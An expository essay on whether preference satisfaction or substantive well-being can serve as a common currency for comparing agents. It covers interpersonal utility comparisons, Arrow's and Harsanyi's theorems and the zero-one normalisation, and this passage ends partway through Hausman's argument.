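# Formal and Substantive Notions of Value as a Common Currency Between Agents

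## What a common currency of value would have to do

A common currency of value is a notion of value that applies to every agent with a stake in a decision and lets someone weigh one agent's gains and losses against another's. An agent is anything that has aims and acts on them, usually a person. Ethics seems to require such a currency wherever helping one agent means a loss for another, as does welfare economics, which evaluates policies by how well off they leave people. The topic also involves metaethics, the study of what evaluative words mean and what could make evaluative claims true, because agents with very different aims may not mean the same thing by "good".

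A common currency of value could be formal or substantive. A formal notion of value is based on whatever each agent prefers and leaves open which things are good, while a substantive notion starts from particular good things, such as pleasure, friendship or health.

Suppose a town owns one empty field. Ruth wants the council to leave it as a meadow because skylarks nest there. Omar wants a football pitch. The officer who has to decide cares about neither birds nor football and wants to be fair to Ruth and Omar.

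She could toss a coin, which gives Ruth and Omar the same chance but ignores what each of them stands to lose. The stakes may be very unequal. Perhaps Omar has three other pitches within walking distance and Ruth has no other meadow. Or she could ask how much each would pay to get their way. Cost-benefit analysis does roughly this, comparing what the winners from a policy would pay to have it with what the losers would need in compensation. But the philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* that what people would pay depends on their wealth as well as their view of the policy, so the method gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. Economists can roughly correct for this, but commonly don't.

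Ruth would settle the matter by counting skylarks and Omar by counting matches, and neither has any reason to accept the other's measure. The officer wants a measure that belongs to neither of them and would let her say whether Ruth would lose more than Omar would gain.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone needs such a general measure. T. M. Scanlon held that people have no general duty to benefit others, only specific duties such as relieving pain, and that they can understand those duties without an account of what makes a life go well. Roger Crisp's reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, applies to the council officer: someone who has several such duties and cannot fulfil them all still has to weigh the benefits against one another.

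### Preference satisfaction and well-being

A preference is a ranking. Ruth prefers the meadow to the pitch if, taking into account everything she cares about, she ranks a town with the meadow above a town with the pitch. Preference satisfaction means that the world is as the agent prefers it to be. Hausman stresses that it doesn't require a feeling of contentment, though the phrase suggests one. Ruth's preference is satisfied if the council leaves the meadow alone, even if she emigrates and never hears of the field again.

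Well-being, which philosophers also call "welfare", is what is good in itself for the one whose life it is. The words "in itself" exclude money and medicine, which are good only for what they lead to. The words "for the one whose life it is" distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. In one of Crisp's examples, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good *for* the painting. In another, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether giving it was good for the donor remains an open question.

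So preference satisfaction and well-being are different ideas, and it takes a theory to connect them. After Ruth has emigrated, one can sensibly ask whether the meadow's survival does her any good. Most economists nevertheless take a person's welfare to coincide with the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Crisp explains this view partly by the difficulty of measurement. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially for anyone comparing one person's experiences with another's. Preferences looked easier to measure because economists could infer them from choices.

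### What is good, how to find out, and why

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson sort theories of well-being by whether they include a view about which things are good. Weig (2019), in *Hausman's Evidential View of Preferences*, describes the distinction as it appears in their textbook with the philosopher Debra Satz. Hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good for anyone and pain the only thing bad, is a substantive theory, and so is any list of goods that includes health or friendship. The theory that well-being is preference satisfaction is formal, because those who hold it have a method for finding out what is good for Ruth but no opinion in advance about what they will find. If the council officer were a hedonist, she could start estimating the pleasures of birdsong and football before meeting either party. With a formal theory, she would have to ask them or watch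 what they choose.

Weig gives two reasons why economists tend to favour formal theories. Many of them see economics as a science free of value judgements and want to stay out of philosophical disputes about the good. They also dislike paternalism, overriding people's wishes for their own benefit, and a theory that defers to each person's preferences seems less likely to license it.

The line between formal and substantive theories can blur. People sometimes prefer things out of ignorance or confusion, so economists often count only the preferences a person would have if rational and well informed. They call this "laundering" preferences. Weig reports Hausman's objection that laundering shifts attention from what people do prefer to what they ought to prefer. With enough laundering, a formal theory starts to become a substantive one, even if its proponents didn't intend that.

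Crisp draws a different distinction, between the enumerative question of which things are good for someone and the explanatory question of what makes those things good for them. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, shows that several people might agree that pleasure is good for us but disagree about why. One might hold that it is good because it is pleasurable, another because it satisfies our desires, another because it is objectively good, and another because Dionysus made it so. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, finds the same contrast in religious ethics. The Ten Commandments list wrong actions, while the divine command theory explains what makes any action wrong, and nobody thinks it helps to treat the two as rival lists.

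The word "formal" has more than one sense in these debates. Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop paper, uses "formal" for theories that answer the explanatory question. A hedonist who holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasurable has a formal theory in that older sense, but a substantive one in Hausman and McPherson's.

Most philosophers have used neither distinction and have sorted theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Desire theorists hold that what is good for someone is whatever fulfils that person's desires, which is close to what economists call preference satisfaction. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives Jeremy Bentham as an example of a hedonist, Thomas Hobbes and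 John Rawls as desire theorists, and Aristotle and Martha Nussbaum as list theorists.

Woodard thinks this scheme is flawed enough to be a hindrance. It has no natural place for some views worth discussing, such as Wayne Sumner's, on which well-being is authentic happiness, or the nihilist view that nothing is good for anyone. It also mixes up Crisp's two questions. "Hedonism" looks like an answer to what is good, and "desire theory" looks like an answer to why it is good, so the two may not be rivals. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasurable experiences are good for us and disagree only about the reason.

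Fletcher adds that hedonism and objective list theories belong together, as two sorts of enumerative theory. The usual reason for separating them is that list theorists count things as good for people regardless of their attitudes, which hedonists supposedly don't. Fletcher's counterexample is an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. A hedonist has to hold that any pleasure this man feels is good for him, although he doesn't want it. Defining pleasure as a sensation the person desires doesn't help, because the ascetic can desire the sensation and still wish, on reflection, not to be in that state. The hedonist will still count it as good for him. List theorists, meanwhile, can put friendship on the list, and friendship partly consists of favourable attitudes towards the friend. So dependence on attitudes can't be what separates hedonists from list theorists.

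Philosophers disagree about how to classify desire theories. Fletcher classes them as purely explanatory. Someone who already accepts that things are good for Ruth because she desires them learns nothing from being told that all and only the things she desires are good for her; he calls that further statement "a spare wheel". Woodard is less sure. "Whatever Smith desires" is an economical list of goods, if not a very informative one, and a theorist could pair it with a quite different explanation, for example that Smith is by nature autonomous and realises that nature by forming and fulfilling desires. Crisp allows that one can put what is in effect the same theory either way. Woodard seems right that the pairing is possible, but most desire theorists intend their theory as an explanation, so Fletcher's classification fits them.

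A desire theory is formal in Hausman and McPherson's sense, because it doesn't specify which things are good, and explanatory in Crisp's, because it explains why they are good. These are different properties. A hedonist who holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasurable has a theory that is both explanatory and substantive. An economist, meanwhile, can use preferences to find out what is good for Ruth without having a theory of what makes it good. Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that economists need not treat preferences as more than evidence of what is good for people, and that this evidence is reliable when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

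### Comparing levels and comparing gains

"Ruth matters more here" could be a level comparison or a unit comparison, and the officer needs to know which. A level comparison is a claim that one agent in one situation is better off than another agent in some situation. For example, most people would say that a man sleeping in a doorway in January is worse off than a commuter walking past. A unit comparison is a claim that one agent's gain or loss is larger than another's. Most people would say that a warm coat would do more for him than for the commuter, who already has three.

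The person who is worse off in that example also has more to gain, but this is not always the case. A hospital has one dose of a painkiller and two patients. One is dying, in pain that the drug would barely relieve. The other is an otherwise healthy woman with a migraine that the drug would end within the hour. The dying patient is far worse off, but the woman would gain more from the drug.

The comparison a decider needs depends on her rule. If she wants to do the most good in total, she needs unit comparisons and can ignore levels, so she gives the dose to the woman with the migraine. If she wants to help whoever is worst off, she has to compare levels first. A unit comparison might be enough for the officer deciding about the field, who could ask whether losing the meadow would be worse for Ruth than losing the pitch would be for Omar.

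### Three tests

A notion of value must pass three tests to serve as a common currency. The test of scope is that it applies to every agent concerned, whatever that agent's goals. The test of comparison is that it makes sense of level comparisons between agents, unit comparisons between them, or both. The test of value is that it measures something it is good to have more of. Without this third test, height would qualify as a common currency between people, since everyone has a height and a tape measure gives exact comparisons of both heights and growth. But no one thinks the council should choose whichever use of the field produces taller residents.

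Formal notions seem to apply to a wide range of agents. Ruth cares about skylarks, Omar about football, and Fletcher's ascetic about the purity of his soul, and all of them have preferences. Most philosophers accept what Crisp's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls invariabilism, the view that one account of well-being covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals and perhaps AI systems. Others defend separate accounts for, say, children and adults, or humans and other animals. If separate accounts are needed, a substantive currency would need something like an exchange rate between kinds of agent. A formal notion handles variety more easily because it can use the same method to find each agent's goods, even when those goods differ. But it requires each agent to have a reasonably coherent ranking, and Hausman notes considerable experimental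 evidence that people's preferences are sometimes circular.

Preferences look much weaker as a basis for comparing people. Ruth ranks the meadow above the pitch and Omar ranks the pitch above the meadow, but their rankings don't show whose loss would be greater. Economists attach numbers to preferences, but without some further rule, each person's scale is arbitrary. According to Hausman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this is why few economists now defend maximising total welfare, and why many have tried to do without comparisons between people. These economists call one outcome a Pareto improvement on another if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other, and call an outcome Pareto efficient if no available change would be a Pareto improvement on it.

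This doesn't help the council officer. Either use of the field goes against somebody's preference, so both are Pareto efficient. Hausman gives a starker case, in which people care only about how much food they get and can always use more. A distribution in which millions starve but no food is wasted is then Pareto efficient, while one in which nobody starves but some food is wasted is not. It is somewhat ironic that preferences leave this problem unsolved, since economists turned to them partly because it was hard to weigh one person's pleasures against another's.

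The doubt about value would remain even if someone solved the problem of comparison. Suppose the officer could establish that a pitch would satisfy Omar's preferences twice as much as a meadow would satisfy Ruth's. She could still ask why more preference satisfaction is better. A formal notion fits every agent because it contains no list of good things, but this also leaves her question open. A hedonist has the opposite problem. Hardly anyone doubts that pleasure is worth having, but the ascetic won't accept it as compensation.

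Desire theorists would answer the officer that fulfilling desires is what makes anything good for anyone. Hausman and McPherson would answer that preferences are only evidence of well-being. If so, well-being is the currency, and preferences measure it well in some conditions and poorly in others. Weig objects that economists still can't avoid the philosophical question, because they need some idea of what well-being is to judge when preferences are good evidence of it.

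## Utility functions and what their numbers mean

Ruth's and Omar's rankings gave the council officer nothing to weigh. Economists would usually turn each ranking into numbers, which they call utilities. The word is older than this use. *Utility* (Broome, 1991) starts from its plain English meaning, usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to one kind of usefulness, an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". John Stuart Mill used it as a short name for the principle that we should judge actions by their usefulness in that sense. For both, more utility was by definition good for somebody.

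In modern economic theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one agent's preferences. One outcome gets a higher number than another if and only if the agent prefers it. So if Ruth prefers the meadow, the meadow has more utility for her, whatever her reasons and whether or not it would do her any good.

Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists switch between the two meanings of "utility". In a social welfare function, which rates states of affairs by everyone's utilities, the word has to mean well-being, or the rating would have no ethical interest. When economists explain how people choose, it means only a representation of preference. Broome thinks this double use encourages them to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for that person. That might be true, but a desire theorist has to argue for it rather than infer it from the shared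 word. Philosophers now use the word in both ways too, although they already had "good", "well-being" and "benefit".

### Putting numbers on preferences

A ranking alone puts few limits on the numbers that can represent it. If Ruth ranks a meadow above an orchard and an orchard above a pitch, then 3, 2, 1 represents her preferences and so does 1000, 2, 1. Utilities that represent only a ranking are called ordinal. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over gambles narrow the choice of numbers much further, if the preferences obey certain axioms. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states four such axioms about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.

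- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both of them doesn't change that.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough for her to prefer it to B, and some other gamble between them is bad enough for her to prefer B.

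If an agent satisfies these axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose Ada's town could use a plot of land for a nature reserve, a concert hall or a stadium, or could do nothing with it. Ada likes the reserve best and the concert hall second, and is indifferent between the stadium and doing nothing. We can assign a utility of 1 to the reserve and 0 to each of the last two options. To find the hall's utility, we offer her a choice between the hall for certain and a gamble that yields the reserve with probability *p* and the stadium otherwise, and adjust *p* until she is indifferent. If that happens when *p* is 10 per cent, the hall has a utility of 0.1 for Ada.

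The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If *u* is a utility function of this kind for Ada, then so is

u' = a + bu, with b positive,

and there are no others. The same freedom exists between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where *a* is 32 and *b* is 1.8. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 10, Ada's utilities for the reserve, the hall, the stadium and nothing become 15, 6, 5 and 5, and they fit all her choices exactly as well as before. So the zero and the unit have no meaning, but the spacing does. On either scale, the step from the hall up to the reserve is nine times the step from the stadium up to the hall. Squaring her original numbers would preserve the ranking but spoil the spacing. The hall would drop to 0.01, as if Ada would swap it for a one-in-a-hundred chance of the reserve, and she wouldn't. Utilities with meaningful spacing are cardinal.

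John Harsanyi, the economist who brought these utilities into ethics, explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) what a difference between two of them means for behaviour. Saying that Ada's utility rises more in moving from A to A' than in moving from B to B' means that she prefers an even chance of A' or B to an even chance of B' or A. Her choices alone are enough to establish this.

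### Ada, Ben and the arbitrary unit

Ben lives in the same town. He would be equally happy with a concert hall or a stadium and has no use for a nature reserve.

| | Reserve | Hall | Stadium | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with Ada's numbers multiplied by 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum narrowly favours the hall, by 1.1 to 1. Multiplying Ada's numbers by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged, over gambles as well as over outcomes, but the sum then favours the reserve by 10 to 2. Someone who wanted the hall could just as legitimately multiply Ben's numbers instead. Rescaling changes only the notation, so a result that it can reverse is not a fact about Ada and Ben.

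Both scales in the original sum ran from 0 to 1 because of how the end points were chosen, so their shared range doesn't by itself show that this sum was the fair one. A rule that everyone's scale must run from 0 to 1 is a further assumption, which doesn't follow from anybody's preferences and needs its own defence.

A statement about utilities is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails this test if the temperatures are 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, because in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50. "Ben would gain more from having the hall instead of the reserve than Ada would lose" also fails, because Ben gains 1 while Ada loses 0.9 on one scale and 9 on another. Statements about which of them is better off fail too. Whatever the town builds, Ada comes out better off than Ben if we add 5 to all her numbers and worse off if we subtract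 5.

List (2002) works out which comparisons remain meaningful under which assumptions in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* Besides level and unit comparisons, he considers zero-line comparisons, which place a person above, at or below a zero that means the same for everyone, such as a border between pleasure and pain. In the table, "own" means that each person's numbers can change differently, and "shared" means that everyone's must change the same way. The last column concerns Arrow's theorem, explained below.

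| Assumption about utilities | Permitted changes | Levels | Units | Zero line | Escapes Arrow's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | own order-preserving change | no | no | no | no |
| Ordinal, common zero line | own change that preserves order and sign | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cardinal, not comparable | own *a*, own *b* | no | no | no | no |
| Ratio scale, levels and units not comparable | own *b* only | no | no | yes | yes |
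| Ordinal, comparable levels | shared order-preserving change | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cardinal, comparable units | own *a*, shared *b* | no | yes | no | yes |
| Cardinal, comparable levels and units | shared *a*, shared *b* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | shared *b* only | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, on their own, belong in the third row. Ada's choices among gambles reveal a great deal about the spacing of her preferences, but they are no more useful than a bare ranking for comparing her preferences with Ben's.

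Moving one person's zero doesn't change which option has the highest total, since adding 5 to all of Ada's numbers raises every total by 5. But it can change the council's choice if the council wants to help whoever is worst off. With the original numbers, the council would then build the hall, which leaves the worse-off person at 0.1 rather than 0. Subtracting 5 from all of Ada's numbers makes her the worse-off person under every option, so the same rule selects the reserve.

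Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and level comparisons between people must also accept unit comparisons. Suppose Ada in a small flat is exactly as well off as Ben in a caravan, and Ada in a large house is exactly as well off as Ben on a farm. Then her gain in moving from the flat to the house equals his in moving from the caravan to the farm, which fixes the ratio between their units. This inference doesn't work with ordinal utilities. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) makes the related point that comparing people's levels of well-being isn't enough to add them up, since everyone could have a place on a single ordinal scale without there being a total.

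In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the properties they are supposed to represent. That seems a sensible response to the Ada and Ben problem, which arises because the numbers have features, such as their size, that correspond to nothing in Ada or Ben. But it doesn't settle whether any property of Ada's gain makes it larger or smaller than Ben's.

### Arrow's theorem

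Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and in 1951 he proved that, without such comparisons, no rule for turning everyone's utilities into one ranking of the options for society can meet four conditions, which List sets out. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual utilities. If everyone gets more utility from one option than from another, society must rank the first option higher. Society's ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. And nobody may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences society always follows regardless of everyone else's. The proof applies when there are three or more options and utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people.

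Dictatorship is the rule that remains because if Ada always gets her way, multiplying her numbers by 10 leaves her ranking, and so the outcome, unchanged. Under a rule that gives some weight to both Ada and Ben, rescaling one person's numbers can change the outcome when they disagree.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities don't avoid Arrow's result if they remain incomparable, even though they contain much more information than rankings. The land example suggests why. Ada's utilities for the reserve and the hall are 1 and 0.1, but different choices of *a* and *b* can turn them into 1000 and 0, or 0.51 and 0.5, or any other pair with the first number larger. Cardinal utilities add information about how the gap between two options compares with the gap to a third. Under Arrow's third condition, the ranking of two options can't depend on a third, so this information can't be used.

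Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out is to allow comparisons between people. They begin with a result that limits the alternative of using information other than utilities. Suppose a rule works for every combination of utilities, uses people's utilities only for the two options it is ranking, and treats two options as equally good if everybody's utilities are the same in both. Then only utilities can affect its ranking. Under such a rule, the council couldn't break the deadlock by noting that the reserve would shelter rare birds, unless the birds already affected somebody's utility.

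If units of utility are comparable between people, the council can add up utilities. If levels are comparable, it can use leximin, which favours the option whose worst-off person is better off and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on. List finds that, for the assumptions in his table, a rule satisfying Arrow's conditions exists exactly when at least one of the three kinds of comparison is meaningful. This result is a strong reason to want a common currency, but it doesn't show that one exists.

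### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that seems to derive a sum of utilities from preferences without assuming any comparisons between people. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism while taking for granted that well-being should be added up. Harsanyi derived the sum from three premises. The first is that each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The second is that the moral ranking, which orders prospects from best to worst overall, satisfies them too. The third is a Pareto principle, which says that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. These premises imply that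 the moral ranking follows a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, an apple has utility *a* for Ann and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. Moral value is set at 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. Let *x* be the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

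Now compare two coin tosses. On the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. On the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. So the two tosses are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. The expected moral value of the first toss is half of *x*, and that of the second is half the value of Ann alone getting an apple plus half the value of Bob alone getting a strawberry. So *x* is the sum of those two values.

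It remains to work out what they are. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's fruit varies, and the moral ranking has to agree with her own. An apple for Ann alone is therefore worth *a* times *w*, where *w* is the moral value of a banana for Ann alone. Likewise a strawberry for Bob alone is worth *s* times *v*, where *v* is the moral value of a banana for Bob alone. Hence

x = wa + vs.

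This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which is true of fruit but not of a single plot of land. Other proofs don't need that assumption, but the weights may not be unique without it.

Not everyone accepts the premises. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself might prefer the first coin toss, which always leaves Ann and Bob with similar luck, to the second, which always favours one of them. Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Others, following the economist Peter Diamond, doubt that a moral ranking should satisfy expected utility theory.

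### Where the weights come from

The weights *w* and *v* are values on the moral scale, and Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine them. With Ada and Ben, the theorem rules out doing nothing. It also rules out the stadium, because Ada prefers the hall and Ben is indifferent between the two. The choice between the reserve and the hall depends on the weights, so the theorem alone doesn't settle what the council should build. On the original scales, the reserve is better if Ada's weight is more than about 1.11 times Ben's, and the hall is better if it is less. Multiplying Ada's numbers by 10 no longer changes the ranking, because her weight must then be divided by 10.

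One can get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The moral ranking then follows the sum of people's utilities, with each person's utility the same function of their well-being. But this principle makes sense only if one can already say when Ann's level of well-being is the same as Bob's, so the argument assumes that well-being can be compared between people.

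In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome took the opposite view, that to choose the weights is to make the comparison. Judging that a benefit to Ada counts for more than a benefit to Ben means judging that it would be better to bring about Ada's. In Broome's view, this ethical judgement helps to determine which benefit is larger, and there need be no prior fact about their sizes that would make the judgement correct. Karni and Weymark describe a similar proposal, which the economist Ken Binmore advocates, that a social observer's choices reveal the comparisons.

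The council officer wanted to know whose loss was greater before she decided, but on Broome's view she finds this out by making the decision. Still, if she satisfies Harsanyi's premises and judges one trade-off between Ada and Ben to be exactly even, that judgement fixes the ratio of their weights, and she has to use the same ratio in every later conflict between them. This makes her judgements consistent, but it gives her no way to answer Ben if he thinks the first one was wrong.

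Scholars also disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons of well-being between people. Harsanyi thought it didn't require them. He compared his result with the theory of decision under uncertainty, in which a rational person has to act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even where she has too little evidence to do so objectively. Someone who accepts his premises must likewise act as if she compared people's utilities. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel defends him by treating the weights as constants with units, like those in physics, instead of pure numbers. A courier might charge £2 per kilogram plus 10p per kilometre without implying that a kilogram is bigger than a kilometre. In the same way, the weights could convert Ada's good and Ben's good into moral value without implying that either of them has more well-being.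 If Nebel is right, there can be a common currency of moral value even where there is none of well-being, but something must still determine the conversion rates.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Sen raised a different objection to Harsanyi in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark later made it precise. Harsanyi claimed to have defended utilitarianism, which is about the sum of well-being, but his theorem is about the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which might not measure well-being. This objection would apply even if Ada were the only person in the world.

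Ada's utility for the concert hall is 0.1 because she would give it up for any better than one-in-ten chance of the reserve. Measured from what the stadium would bring her, the hall may bring her only a tenth as much benefit as the reserve. Or it may bring her nearly a third as much, and she likes taking risks. She would choose the same gambles in either case. Arrow warned in 1951 that using these utilities to evaluate policies would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income.

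Harsanyi replied that such a function expresses the importance a person attaches to various goals, and that "as its name shows, it is a utility function". Broome thinks the word "utility" was bound to cause exactly this confusion. Harsanyi needed to assume that how good a prospect is for someone depends only on the expected amount of well-being in it. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have relied on it in 1738. Suppose the goodness of a person's day is the number of hours she spends on deep problems in philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none, though many people would think the certain hour better.

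Suppose two people could each have 5 units of well-being, or one could have 10 and the other none. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, Harsanyi's theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipient is, and utilitarianism would be false. On Harsanyi's premises, the correct attitude to inequality between people must match the correct attitude to risk within one life.

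Broome rejects Harsanyi's own reply and offers a better one. He suggests that one amount of well-being is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other, as we do in judging gambles. If a guaranteed outcome is better for Ada than an even chance of something better or something worse, that may be because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Broome admits that this is weak evidence by itself, since the risk might be bad in its own right. But Harsanyi's theorem implies that the same utilities also determine how much one person's gains and losses count against another's, where nobody's dislike of risk is at issue. This makes it more plausible that the utilities measure well-being. Prioritarians can still reject that conclusion, but they then need another account of what an amount of well-being is.

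Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) argue from the utilitarian side. They assume that the classical utilitarian ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms and the Pareto condition, and prove that the quantities a utilitarian adds up must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A critic who thinks that well-being is something else has to say which of those conditions utilitarians should give up. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they haven't shown that everyone gets equal weight.

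Greaves thinks the objection is mostly about words, "a semantic storm in a teacup". She compares well-being to the size of cubic boxes in a warehouse. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suspects that before the 1940s people could likewise say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of "well-being" didn't fix how much better. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to adopt a precise meaning and show that utilitarianism, understood that way, is true.

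Another good way to measure amounts of well-being would help Sen's case, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk collect several. Health economists ask how many years in a poor state of health are as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that each extra year in a given state adds the same amount of well-being. Others propose ranking exchanges directly, so that swapping A for B might be better than swapping C for D. That approach assumes less about how well-being works, but it requires people to rank exchanges as well as outcomes.

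Weymark maintains his position in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He grants that one reply, from Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat these utilities as cardinal. He finds that another of Broome's proposals depends on facts about strength of preference as well as on the expected utility axioms.

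Greaves seems right that Harsanyi needn't have been confusing two well-understood quantities. But her defence is less useful to someone who hoped that preferences alone would supply the currency, because she and Broome both restate the theorem in terms of what is *better for* each person, not what each person prefers. A hedonist can use that version as easily as a desire theorist can, but both must already know which prospects are better for Ada. Greaves also accepts the separate objection about weights, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum.

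## Ways of putting different agents' utilities on one scale

Ada's and Ben's preferences don't determine the weights, so any weights have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale of each person's utility function so that the numbers can be added or compared. Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, doubted that adding one man's happiness to another's made sense. "You might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears", he wrote, in a passage that Binmore takes as a motto in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009). A grocer can add apples to pears by weight or by price, but the two totals may rank baskets differently, and the fruit doesn't determine which total matters.

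List argues that no amount of evidence about behaviour could settle which scale is right. He thinks two kinds of extra assumption could settle it: that certain states of affairs have the same significance for everyone, or that utility has a fixed connection with something observable. The rules that economists and philosophers have proposed each add something different to people's preferences.

### Hausman and the zero-one rule

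The best-known rule gives each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Adding up the resulting utilities is known among economists as relative utilitarianism. Ada's and Ben's numbers already have this form, so the concert hall beats the nature reserve by 1.1 to 1.

People have usually defended the zero-one rule as fair, somewhat like giving each person one vote. Hausman defended it on other grounds in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), as part of an argument against the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being. He argued that anyone who takes the theory literally has to accept the rule, that the rule's comparisons between people are ethically unacceptable, and that the theory must therefore be false.

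He first asks what there is to compare. According to the theory, Ada is well off to the extent that the world sits high in her preference ranking. Comparing her with Ben therefore means comparing where the world sits in each of their rankings. Their moods and health matter only as things they have preferences about.

If the rankings are merely ordinal, it makes no sense to compare the sizes of gains, even for Ada alone. Levels might still be compared by position, and the hall is second on Ada's list of four. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes a rule on which two people are equally well off if their outcomes have the same position number. But if the council had drawn up ten designs for the reserve, and Ada liked them all better than the hall, the hall would fall from second place to eleventh, though nothing about Ada would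 have changed. Hausman argues that there is no correct way to count alternatives. Once gambles count as alternatives too, there are infinitely many above and below anything in the middle of a ranking. He adds that even a correct count would be morally irrelevant, because it would depend on accidents such as what a person happens to have imagined. The only places that can be compared across rankings are therefore the top, the bottom, and somewhere in between. Hausman also rejected the appeal to extended sympathy, in which someone imagines living each person's life with that person's preferences.

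Cardinal utilities give the distances between outcomes as well as their order. These distances don't help to compare people if the scale has no ends, because every outcome then has an infinite distance above and below it for everybody. If the scale has a top and a bottom, each outcome lies some fraction of the way up, and Hausman held that comparing these fractions is the only correct way to compare people's utilities.

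One objection is that Ada's worst outcome might be worse for her than Ben's is for him. Hausman replies that at the bottom of a ranking, none of a person's preferences are satisfied, so neither Ada nor Ben can be less satisfied than the other. Anyone who still thinks Ada is worse off must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, perhaps pain.

Hausman also argues from a change of preferences. Suppose Ada and Ben both have their best outcomes, and someone claims that Ben is better off. Ada's preferences then change to match Ben's, and the world changes so that she still has her best outcome. Her preferences are completely satisfied both before and after, so according to the theory her well-being hasn't changed. But she is now in the same position as Ben, so if the claim is true, her well-being has risen. He concludes, without any premise about fairness, that everyone who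 has their best outcome must be equally well off, and so must everyone who has their worst.

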